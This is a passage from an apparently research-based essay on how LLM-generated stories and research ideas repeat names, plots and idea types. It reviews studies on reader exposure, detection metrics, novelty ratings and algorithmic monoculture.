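One small trial shows that a small sample can miss sameness. The team had GPT-4 write a story piece by piece, using the highest-scoring of 100 candidates for each piece. The story scored as high as human writing when the team sampled 20 continuations from each point where it was cut. With 100 continuations from each point, it scored 6.4 points below a human story for the same prompt, because the larger sample contained echoes that the smaller one had missed.

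### Two tests with human judges

In the first test, four people read nine Llama 3 stories one segment at a time and rated how surprising each of the 159 segments was, from 1 to 3. The Sui Generis score had a correlation of 0.55 with their average rating, which is higher than the correlation of 0.38 to 0.49 between each judge's ratings and the average of the other three. The judges agreed with the score mostly at the extremes and found a wide range of segments with middling scores mildly surprising.

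This test concerns surprise within a single story. A judge can find a twist predictable without having seen it elsewhere, or be surprised by a twist that the model uses constantly. The test supports the score as a measure of predictability but doesn't show that readers notice repetition across stories.

The second test comes closer. Four judges looked at 20 pairs, each with a plot segment and a continuation, and answered yes, no or partially to whether the continuation contained a similar development. They had the same instructions as GPT-4. The table shows how well each automatic method matched the judges' average answer.

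| Method | Correlation with the judges |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's plot check | 0.85 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.46 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.33 |
| N-gram diversity | 0.23 |
| Compression ratio | 0.07 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 20 pairs. The 95 percent intervals, by the usual approximation, are about 0.65 to 0.94 for the plot check and 0.07 to 0.77 for embeddings. Agreement among the judges was only fair (a kappa of 0.33), so even people comparing two passages side by side can disagree about whether the same thing happens in both. Compression did worst, as one would expect of a method that misses paraphrase.

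### How many stories it takes to meet a repeat

A reader can't notice that a detail recurs before meeting it twice. If the detail appears in a share p of a model's stories, and the stories are independent of one another, the chance of meeting it at least twice in n stories is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chance that a reader never meets the detail and the chance that they meet it exactly once, so the result is the chance that they meet it at least twice. For the bakery, with p = 0.16, that chance is about 18 percent after five stories and 49 percent after ten. For the second left, with p = 0.5, it is 81 percent after five. After one story it is zero for any detail, however common.

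Stories have many details, so a reader is likely to see some detail repeated before any particular one repeats. If a model had ten such habits, each as common as the bakery and independent of the rest, a reader of five stories would have about an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one habit twice.

These are the chances of encountering a detail, and people won't remember every bakery they read about. The Kafka figures also apply only to someone who reads several continuations of the same opening, which few people besides researchers do. A detail matters in ordinary reading only if it recurs when the requests are different or specify very little.

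### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by giving five bare requests, such as "Tell me a story", to four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, the name Elias in 26.5 percent and Elara in 13.1 percent. At least one of eleven words, including these three, "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

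By the formula above, someone who read five of these stories would have about a 40 percent chance of coming across a character named Elias at least twice. For someone who read ten, the chance would be 79 percent. Readers of human fiction are not used to seeing the name this often. It occurs about once in 400 words in the AI stories, but only about once in 370,000 words, or once in three or four books, in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

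According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026), a software engineer named Daniel May noticed the recurring name "Elias Thorne" earlier that year, before the Cornell researchers published their study. He saw that Google searches for the name had begun only in late 2025, then asked several chatbots for stories and got similar tales of lighthouses, clockmakers and explorers. The name has also spread to self-published books and YouTube, so people who never use a chatbot may come across it, but it is unknown how many of them have made the connection.

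Earlier models also reused character names, though different ones. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) compared 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models. The newest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, often named characters Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever kind of author the prompt told it to imitate. The two older models, which had less alignment training, were less repetitive.

Hamilton and Mimno found that the repetition does not come from models copying what is common in their training data. They searched the data for OLMo 3, the one model whose training texts are public. Of the 78,958 stories used after the base model's training, only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words. The share was low at every stage, though it rose from 3.0 percent in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the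 other stories contained copyrighted characters or sexual material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models away from such content and toward the few harmless stories that remain, but they leave testing this idea to others.

### Banning a model's favorite names

Names are easy to count, which makes them useful for testing whether this kind of repetition can be removed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Most of the stories were based on a set of five pictures or words that they had to include. The paper's main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name, which is one minus the Simpson index, apart from a small correction for sample size. The chance averaged 7.3 percent. Ten characters form 45 pairs, so a reader who met ten random characters from a typical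 model would find about three pairs with matching names.

Telling a model to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce the chance of a match, which rose slightly, though luck could explain the increase. A reader who notices the name Elara and asks for a less predictable one may therefore get Elara again.

Banning a list of each model's 20 favorite names worked better, but new favorites appeared. Google's Gemma began to use "Hemlock", which appeared 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused phrases began to use "Fitzwilliam". The study calls this a balloon effect, because squeezing the repetition in one place makes it bulge in another. With the list in place, the average chance of a match was about 1.6 percent, less than a quarter of what it had been, so the study's own averages don't support its description of the new names as concentrating just as heavily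 as the old ones.

Fewer of the replacements were real names. In English, the share of characters whose first name appears in official records fell from 52 to 20 percent, and in German from 43 to 9 percent. A reader might stop noticing Elara and start noticing that every character has a fantasy name. The ban backfired with Llama 3.3, which had seldom named its characters before. Given a list of forbidden names, it called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

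In the team's own method, the model writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. Software counts the names used across all the model's stories and rejects any that have become too common. This cut the chance of a match to 0.4 percent. Asking for several sets with probabilities produced most of the improvement, even without the count.

Three annotators, one of them the study's first author, then read pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In the 12 comparisons between the new method and ordinary output, the majority found the new method's names more natural in 6, the ordinary names more natural in 2, and had no clear preference in 4. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. A weak result is also to be expected, because the method's benefit appears across several hundred stories, and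 a reader who sees the name Elara in only one has no reason to object to it.

### Plot habits that survive a change of style

Readers can easily spot a recurring lighthouse, but they might feel repeated habits in how stories are built without being able to name them. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for these structural habits in 61,608 stories of around 5,000 words each. They took 10,272 human stories from published books, used a model to infer a writing prompt that could have led to each one, and gave the prompts to five recent models.

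The team then had GPT-5.1 reduce a sample of 600 stories to outlines, compare the outlines for each prompt, and propose questions that would distinguish the sources. This produced 304 narrative features, each a question with a fixed set of answers. One feature is how often the story jumps in time, and another is whether the protagonist's choices or outside events resolve the plot. Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions for every story. The team then set aside 47 features related to style, leaving 257.

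A classifier that used only these 257 answers separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2 percent. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes, and each score weighs missed stories and false alarms equally. It's a better guide than accuracy here because five of every six stories are by AI, so a program that labeled every story "AI" would be right 83 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 45 percent. Adding the style features raised the classifier's macro-F1 to 96.0 percent.

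The differences behind the score are ones that an attentive reader could see:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

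None of these would identify a single story as AI-written, since half of the human narrators explain the theme too. Someone who read many AI stories might get tired of having the lesson spelled out, even if every story taught a different one.

When the team edited clichés and overwrought passages out of 278 stories by Gemini, the macro-F1 for detecting the stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent. Readers who recognize AI fiction by its sentence-level style might miss it after such an edit, but the plot habits would still be there to notice.

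The AI stories also lay closer together than the human ones. If each story is a point whose position depends on its answers, the centers of any two models' stories were 4.3 units apart on average, while the human center was 6.6 units from the models' centers. Human stories lay 33.2 units from their own center on average, and AI stories 27.4. Similarly, readers in D K and Hatzel's triplet judgments usually found two AI stories closer to each other than to a human one. But AI stories still vary widely, typically lying several times farther from their own center than the centers lie from each other, so the models share tendencies rather than a single plot.

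Some of the extra variety in the human stories comes from the number of writers. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that the human stories are by many authors, including Joyce Carol Oates and Stephen King. Each group of AI stories comes from a single model, and one prolific novelist's stories might cluster as tightly. The number of writers is a weaker explanation for why the five models are close to one another, since they come from five different companies.

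Russell and colleagues also call a story rare if it is far from its 25 nearest neighbors. By this measure, the average human story is rarer than 71 percent of the collection, compared with 49 percent for the average AI story. This result needs more caution because AI stories make up five-sixths of the collection and each has up to four others by AI on the same prompt, so they start with more potential neighbors.

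### How much of the likeness comes from the prompt

Two stories written from one detailed prompt will be alike whoever writes them. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, uses the StoryScope data to examine this. He compares the distance between two models' stories for the same prompt with the distance between their stories for different prompts on similar subjects:

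convergence index = (distance for similar prompts − distance for the same prompt) ÷ distance for similar prompts

If stories for similar prompts are 0.40 apart and stories for the same prompt are 0.24 apart, the index is 0.40, because the second distance is 40 percent smaller. Across 213 features and 10,248 prompts, the index was 0.409. Ignoring the features most closely related to each prompt's wording hardly changed it (0.406). The index fell to 0.250 when stricter matching kept only the 690 prompts that had a very similar counterpart, and to 0.174 when matching was stricter still.

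The index can't show that the remainder comes from the models themselves. Even a closely matched prompt lacks some details of the original, and those details alone could make the same-prompt stories more alike. Sedaghat Payam warns against treating the result as a tendency independent of prompts. The data also included no independently written human stories for the same prompts, and people given identical instructions would presumably score above zero too.

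AI stories differ more when their prompts differ, even if the subjects are similar. Someone who reads AI fiction from many sources will therefore see less sameness than someone who keeps regenerating one story.

The study also tested whether the automatic features match what a person sees. Sedaghat Payam reviewed the answers to 14 of the questions for 400 stories, starting from AI-suggested labels and without knowing which model wrote each story. Stories for the same prompt were, on average, more than twice as far apart by his answers (0.320) as by StoryScope's (0.138), and the convergence index for those prompts fell from 0.380 to 0.187 when calculated from his answers. His answers matched the software's 85.5 percent of the time on who narrates the story, but only 28.5 percent of the time on whether the protagonist takes the initiative.

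Labels from one reader aren't enough to show which set is right, and inconsistent labeling would also make the stories look more different from each other. Russell and colleagues had reported close agreement between people and the software on 240 answers (a kappa of 0.84). Still, a person who read these stories closely saw more variety in them than the software measured, which is a reason not to assume that readers perceive all the clustering StoryScope measures.

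### What editors and teachers report

Magazine editors may read more unsolicited stories than anyone, and some were complaining about AI submissions within months of ChatGPT's release. Their accounts are anecdotal. Fortune (2023) reported that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories in February 2023 because so many appeared to be AI-generated. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told Kotaku that the submissions behind its bans were "formulaic and of poor quality".

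Clarke had plenty of opportunity to see patterns because the magazine received so many submissions. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) recalls that spam submissions used to be infrequent and mostly plagiarized. Willison's summary of that account, also titled *A Concerning Trend*, reports that 38 percent of that month's submissions were spam that led to bans. Tangermann's *Editors of Sci-Fi Magazine Disgusted* quotes a later remark that the magazine was on track to get as many generated stories as legitimate ones.

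But little of this testimony is about sameness. "Formulaic" could mean that the stories resembled one another or that each followed a stock plot, and most of the complaints are about bad writing and wasted time. According to Mezha.Media, an editor named Williams told a reporter that she goes through suspected AI stories as quickly as she can. Her remark suggests that she recognizes them early, but it doesn't explain how. Editors also can't count the stories that fooled them. Clarke suspected that some less obvious submissions were generated, but he couldn't prove it. All of this testimony concerns the models of early 2023, before names like Elias Thorne became common.

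The evidence from teachers is thinner. Xu and colleagues say that teachers whose students use these models know the disappointment of reading many outputs for one prompt. They cite a website for educators but don't quote a teacher or describe a survey. The claim is plausible, though. If ten students turned in AI essays on the same question, their teacher would have a 49 percent chance of seeing a detail as common as the bakery at least twice.

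### Which repetitions the metrics register

Wording metrics should pick up a repeated title or a stock opening line. They do poorly with repeated plot developments, as the test with 20 pairs showed, and embeddings do only moderately well.

Both kinds of metric can miss repeated names. When the name-tracking method cut matches by 95 percent, the share of distinct two-word sequences in the stories changed by less than 0.01. A milder version of the method lowered average embedding similarity by only 0.013. A name takes up a few words in a story of several hundred, so calling a hundred heroines Elara barely changes these metrics. The repetition can still matter a great deal to a reader, because a name is one of the easiest things to remember about a character.

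Purpose-built measures do better. A simple count finds repeated names, the plot check finds repeated events, and StoryScope's questions find habits such as explaining the theme. For each, someone must decide in advance what kind of repetition to look for. The Sui Generis score also requires many model calls, about 910 for a 500-word story.

Very few experiments follow readers over time, and none of the studies in this section tracked the same people from their first AI story to their fiftieth. The exposure formula shows when a reader has had the chance to notice a repeat, but nobody has measured how many chances people need before they notice one.

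The name-tracking method would make such an experiment fairly easy. Researchers could send volunteers one AI story a day for two months, on varied subjects, and ask them now and then whether anything seemed familiar. Half would get the stories with the model's usual names, and the other half would get the same stories with names that rarely repeat. If the first group noticed much earlier, the repeated names would be making readers notice the sameness. If both groups noticed at about the same time, readers must be noticing the plots.

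## Expert novelty ratings and duplicated research ideas

Experts can miss repetition even when their job is to judge originality, which is more surprising than people missing a repeated name or plot when they read stories for pleasure. In the best-known study of AI research ideas, specialists rated a model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers, although software had classed about 95 percent of the model's initial ideas as near-duplicates.

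### A blind comparison with 104 researchers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 natural language processing researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Of the 104, 49 wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both. Every idea was about prompting (how to word and organize requests to a language model) and belonged to one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or writing better code. For each human idea, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic.

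To hide where each idea came from, the team had the writers and the system fill in the same template, then used a language model to rewrite every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human and AI proposals apart were right half the time.

Reviewers scored novelty from 1 to 10. A 5 meant an idea differed from existing ones but not by enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant the difference was probably enough. Human ideas averaged 4.84, and the AI ideas that the system ranked highest averaged 5.64. A third set, which the study's first author picked by hand from the system's output, averaged 5.81. The AI ideas still scored higher when Si and colleagues averaged the scores for each idea, and when they compared scores by the same reviewer. The gap between the human ideas and the top-ranked AI ideas is a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores follow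 a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for a top-ranked AI idea would be higher than one for a human idea about 62 percent of the time.

The human ideas may not have been a very strong baseline. Most of the writers (37 of 49) came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on the best and worst ideas 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score for any single idea is therefore unreliable, but an average over more than a hundred reviews is much more reliable.

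### From 4,000 ideas to 200

Reviewers read only the AI ideas that remained after a long selection process. For each topic, Claude wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Its instructions included ten relevant papers, the titles of all the ideas it had already generated, and a request not to repeat those ideas.

Software then compared each seed idea with every earlier one on the same topic. It counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, a threshold the team had chosen by looking at pairs of ideas. The share of non-duplicates fell from batch to batch until their total hardly grew. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5 percent) were left. The system expanded these into full proposals and ranked them using pairwise comparisons. Reviewers saw only a handful from each topic.

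The reviewers had no chance to notice the duplicates, because the software had removed them. The review form also had no question about duplicates. It defined novelty as a difference from existing work, meaning papers online before July 2024, so if Claude proposed the same unpublished method twenty times, each copy would deserve the same high score.

The count of 200 distinct ideas is approximate. It could be too low because the published definition counts idea C as a duplicate if it is very close to B, and B is very close to A, even when C is only loosely related to A. It could also be too high, because two versions of one idea can fall just below the similarity threshold. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, embedding similarity matched readers' judgments of meaning only moderately. No panel of readers checked the duplicates behind the count of 200.

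It's also unclear how often people would repeat each other, since nobody has collected 4,000 human ideas on one of these topics. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) made a rough comparison in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They took the titles of up to 100 AI proposals and 100 human papers on each of twelve topics and measured how far each title's embedding lay from its group's center. The average squared distance for the AI titles was 0.76 times the human figure, so a typical AI title lay about 13 percent closer to its center. The gap is modest, but the AI proposals had already been through the duplicate filter.

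One reason for the repetition may be that a model's early ideas influence its later ones. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this fixation and report that people do it too. They also report that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people, so starting a new session doesn't solve the problem. Limited memory can increase the repetition. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, the version of GPT-4 could keep track of only about 80 ideas at once, and the researchers had to give it summaries of the earlier ones to stop it from repeating them.

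### How many ideas a reviewer would have to read

Suppose the team had skipped the filter and given reviewers random seed ideas on one topic. If there are N different ideas and all are equally common, the chance that a reviewer of n ideas meets at least one duplicate is:

1 − (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × ... × (1 − (n − 1)/N)

With 200 distinct ideas, a reviewer who reads four has a chance of 1 − (199/200 × 198/200 × 197/200), or about 3 percent, of seeing the same idea more than once. Reviewers in the study wrote 3.8 reviews on average and seven at most. The chance is only 10 percent for a reviewer who reads seven ideas, and reaches 50 percent at about 17. These figures overstate the chance, because people wrote some of the proposals each reviewer read and many reviewers covered more than one topic.

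In practice, a model produces some ideas more often than others, which makes duplicates more likely. If 200 ideas are equally common, the chance that two randomly drawn ones match (one minus the Simpson index) is 0.5 percent. If 20 of those ideas make up half of the output and the other 180 share the rest equally, the chance rises to 1.4 percent. The table shows how this changes a reviewer's chance of seeing a duplicate.

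| Ideas read | Chance of a duplicate, 200 equally common ideas | Chance of a duplicate, 20 favorites make up half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 8% |
| 7 | 10% | 25% |
| 11 | 24% | 53% |
| 17 | 50% | 84% |

The split into favorites and rarities is invented, but there is some evidence that some ideas come up more often than others. Gupta and Pruthi ran the same system with 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000 and got 138 different ones. If 200 ideas were equally common, 500 random draws should include about 184 of them. With the 20 favorites, the expected number is about 155, which is closer to 138. The comparison is rough because the topics were different and Claude had been told to avoid earlier titles, so the draws weren't independent.

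Someone who reads four ideas is unlikely to see the repetition. The study's first author was best placed to notice it, having gone through the system's proposals to choose the third set, but those proposals had already been filtered.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A high first score can also mislead when an idea isn't a duplicate. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. The AI system had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers spent about 100 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

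| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Novelty scores fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and by 0.01 for the human ones, a significant difference. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind on every score, but with only 43 projects, those gaps could be due to chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas turned out better.

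Si and colleagues' explanation is mostly about quality. Reviewers of a proposal often assume that the method will work, while reviewers of a finished paper can see whether it did and whether the experiments were sound. Some AI proposals also included expensive tests. One had a plan for native speakers to rate the model's answers, and this plan impressed its first reviewers, but the researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas, and leaving those ideas out of the analysis didn't change the overall result.

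The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since the methods hadn't changed. Perhaps an impressive description seems less original once a reader can see what the code does. The later reviewers were also different people reviewing different material, but this was true for the human ideas too, and their novelty scores hardly changed.

A smaller test suggests the same thing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge given only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs.

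### Experts who went looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to presume that the ideas in a total of 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to find the originals. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by another automated system, The AI Scientist.

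The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. For documents with a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents still had a 4 or 5, or 18 if we include those whose scores couldn't be checked because the earlier authors couldn't be reached.

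Two of the four published examples from the novelty study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper calls the same structure a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matches too. The original reviewers had given the proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10, just above the bar for a major conference. The review form encouraged them to search for related work, and in 80 of the study's 298 reviews, reviewers linked to earlier papers to argue that a method wasn't novel. But searching for "resonance graph" wouldn't necessarily turn up a paper that used the older term.

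With 50 documents, the true rate of such overlap could be from about 14 to 37 percent. The instructions also encouraged the experts to find copying, and in four cases the earlier paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more. More importantly, the experts never examined human proposals in the same way. Reviewers in the novelty study said that many human ideas applied known techniques to new problems, so a suspicious reader would probably have found overlap in those ideas too.

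Software had similar trouble when it wasn't given the original. In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude recognized the copy 88.8 percent of the time when it had both texts, but only 51.3 percent when it first had to find the original with a search engine. People are also fairly good at comparing two texts side by side, but the reviewers struggled because they had only one.

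Reviewers who know the literature can catch a copied method, but they can't tell that a model's ideas repeat each other unless they see its other ideas too.

### Different ideas of the same type

Ideas can also be alike without being duplicates. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they collected four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Another model labeled every idea, human and AI, with one of seven reasons for doing the research and one of seven types of method.

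The models proposed connecting research areas or combining existing methods more often than people did. Depending on the model, 47.1 to 64.2 percent of AI ideas started from the observation that two areas of research were disconnected, compared with 12.1 percent of human ideas. The proposed method combined or unified existing approaches in 22.5 to 38.7 percent of AI ideas and 5.1 percent of human ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that others had confused.

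Chen and colleagues measured the overall range of ideas with normalized entropy, which divides the Shannon index by its highest possible value for seven categories. It is 1 if all the categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one. The human papers scored 0.926 for the reasons behind the research, while the models scored 0.550 to 0.758. The gap was smaller for methods, where the human papers scored 0.920 and the models 0.723 to 0.879. Letting a model reason at length before answering narrowed the range of ideas further. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of ideas about connecting areas from 49.7 to 71.1 percent.

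Readers should encounter this kind of sameness much more often than exact duplicates. The model that proposed connecting separate areas least often did so in 47.1 percent of its ideas. Someone who reads four of them has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least two that do this, compared with about 7 percent for four human ideas. The study didn't test whether readers notice the repetition, and they might not, since one idea might connect two theories of protein folding and the next two ways of training a robot.

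The size of the gap is also uncertain. The human ideas came from thousands of different teams and had passed peer review, while each model's ideas were first attempts. Chen and colleagues prompted the models to find gaps across the papers provided, which may have encouraged ideas that bridge those papers, though they report that other wordings gave the same pattern. Two of the researchers checked the labels and largely agreed with the software, but they used the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories.

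### One suggestion each for 24 researchers

Researchers who ask an AI for ideas about their own work usually don't see what it suggests to their colleagues. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) imitated this situation in a small pilot in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. They chose 24 AI researchers, eight from each of three areas, and gave a Claude model each person's biography and list of publication titles. The model suggested one research direction per person.

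By the same 0.8 threshold, the 24 suggestions contained 22 distinct ideas, because two pairs of researchers had received near-duplicates. All four of those suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The software counted them as two ideas, but a person who read them together might well have seen a single theme.

Each suggestion looked reasonable for the person who got it. On average, a language model scored the directions 0.765 out of 1 for how well they suited their recipients, and 0.594 for how well they suited other people in the pilot. Someone in a matching pair would have had no reason to complain, and could have discovered the match only by talking to the other person in the pair.

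Twenty-four people are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the pilot had no human advisers for comparison. A supervisor who advised eight researchers in medical imaging might also suggest uncertainty as a topic to more than one of them.

### Measuring the whole pool

A novelty score is evidence that an expert who read one proposal, and perhaps searched for an hour or less, didn't recognize it as existing work. The score can help someone decide whether to read further, but it doesn't measure how often the same system produces the same idea. Measuring that requires a second number that describes the unfiltered output.

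In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 research ideas with ten models and varied how the software chose papers for the model to read. Compared with giving the model no papers, four of the five methods raised the diversity of the pooled ideas by 10.2 to 18.1 percent and the fifth left it almost unchanged, but average novelty scores hardly differed. Ideas based on the same set of papers became less diverse with every method, so the gain came from giving the model different papers each time. Language models did the scoring, and their novelty ratings agreed only moderately to fairly well with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 20 ideas.

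The share of ideas that are unique is a poor choice for the second number, because it depends on how many ideas the system generates. In Si and colleagues' system, about 28 percent of ideas were unique at 500 generated, but only 5 percent were at 4,000. Xu and colleagues point out in their study of personalized suggestions that average similarity can be low even when there are close matches, because most pairs are unrelated. Suppose 24 people receive 12 ideas, each given to two people, and different ideas have a similarity of 0.1. The average over all pairs is only 0.14, although each person's idea is identical to someone else's. Xu and colleagues prefer to measure how similar each idea is to its nearest neighbor, which would give 1 here. But that number tends to rise as a pool grows, so it's only fair for comparing pools of the same size.

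The chance that two randomly chosen ideas match avoids both problems. If the ideas come from separate sessions on the same topic, it is the chance that two people who each ask once will get the same idea. It does not measure whether such duplication harms a field.

A match rate for human researchers would also be needed, but the novelty study was too small to provide one. Its 49 human ideas form 173 pairs within the same topic. If those ideas matched as often as ideas from a model with 200 equally common ones, the expected number of matching pairs would be less than one. A model's match rate is easier to measure, since 1,000 random pairs of its seed ideas would contain about ten matches at a rate of 1 percent. A panel of 79 reviewers, as many as in the original study, could judge those 1,000 pairs at about 13 each. Their judgments would also show whether experts agree with the software about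 what counts as a duplicate.

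## Is sameness that no reader notices a real harm?

People can lose something without noticing. If ten laboratories test the same compound for a disease and it fails, a patient may be worse off than if one laboratory had tried something else, and may never learn why. AI-assisted writing could do similar harm by removing ideas that somebody would have used. But a drop in variety can also be harmless, so anyone who calls it a harm has to say what people lose.

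### Ten teams and one idea

Suppose ten teams are trying to solve the same problem, and each idea has a 10 percent chance of working. If the teams pursue ten independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Suppose ten teams each try an idea that has a 10 percent chance of working. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 65 percent. If an AI suggests the same idea to all ten teams, and it works either for everyone or for no one, that chance is only 10 percent. No team has a reason to complain, because its own chance of success is still 10 percent. The expected number of successful teams is one in both cases, but with a shared idea all the successes come at once, which is a waste if the world needs only one solution.

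The group can be worse off even when the AI helps every team. If the shared idea has a 30 percent chance of working, each team's chance of success has tripled, but the chance that at least one team succeeds has fallen from 65 to 30 percent.

One reply is that success depends on execution as well as the idea. Suppose half of all ideas are sound, and a team with a sound idea has a 20 percent chance of making it work. Each team's chance of success is still 10 percent, but ten teams that share an idea now have a 45 percent chance of at least one success, because they get ten attempts to carry it out. Sharing still lowers the group's chance by 20 percentage points, much less than the original 55.

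Complete overlap is also rare. In the pilot that gave 24 researchers one suggestion each, 22 of the suggestions were distinct. If each idea had a 10 percent chance of success, 24 distinct ideas would give a 92 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90 percent.

The ten-team example also applies only where one success is enough for everybody, as with the discovery of a vaccine. A thousand families who want a bedtime story each need a good one, and it does them no harm if the stories are the same. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Their finding has the same structure as the example, but nobody has shown that families reading such stories would lose anything.

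### When everyone relies on the same algorithm

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole harvest if every field has the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster.

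In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the same ranking, including any mistakes in it. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has made one hire and must decide whether to take the next name on its list or meet again to draw up a new one. The new list is better on average under conditions that hold for some standard models of error.

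They prove that under these conditions there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that each firm should use, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. A firm would never discover this by comparing the algorithm with the evaluators for its own hiring alone.

The best-known objection to monoculture is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same people will be turned away everywhere, a worry Bommasani and colleagues (2022) raise in *Picking on the Same Person*. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared ranking doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people are left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

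This reply doesn't carry over well to writing, because stories and ideas have no such limit. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a similar case. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that share a ranking probably would shut out more people. Similarly, any number of assistants can tell the story of the lighthouse keeper, because one assistant's use of a plot doesn't prevent another from using it.

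Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that monoculture reduces exploration. They imagine people who arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. In a monoculture, everyone consults the same record, while in a "polyculture", people belong to separate groups that each keep their own. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who shares that record abandons it, and none of them collects the results that would correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a society with a single record is more likely to end up unable to identify the better option.

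Suppose a group has a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of giving up on the better option too early. A society with one record then has a 20 percent chance of losing that option. If five groups keep separate records and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five lose it is about 0.03 percent. Some groups may still be using the worse option, though, and they will benefit only if somebody compares the records.

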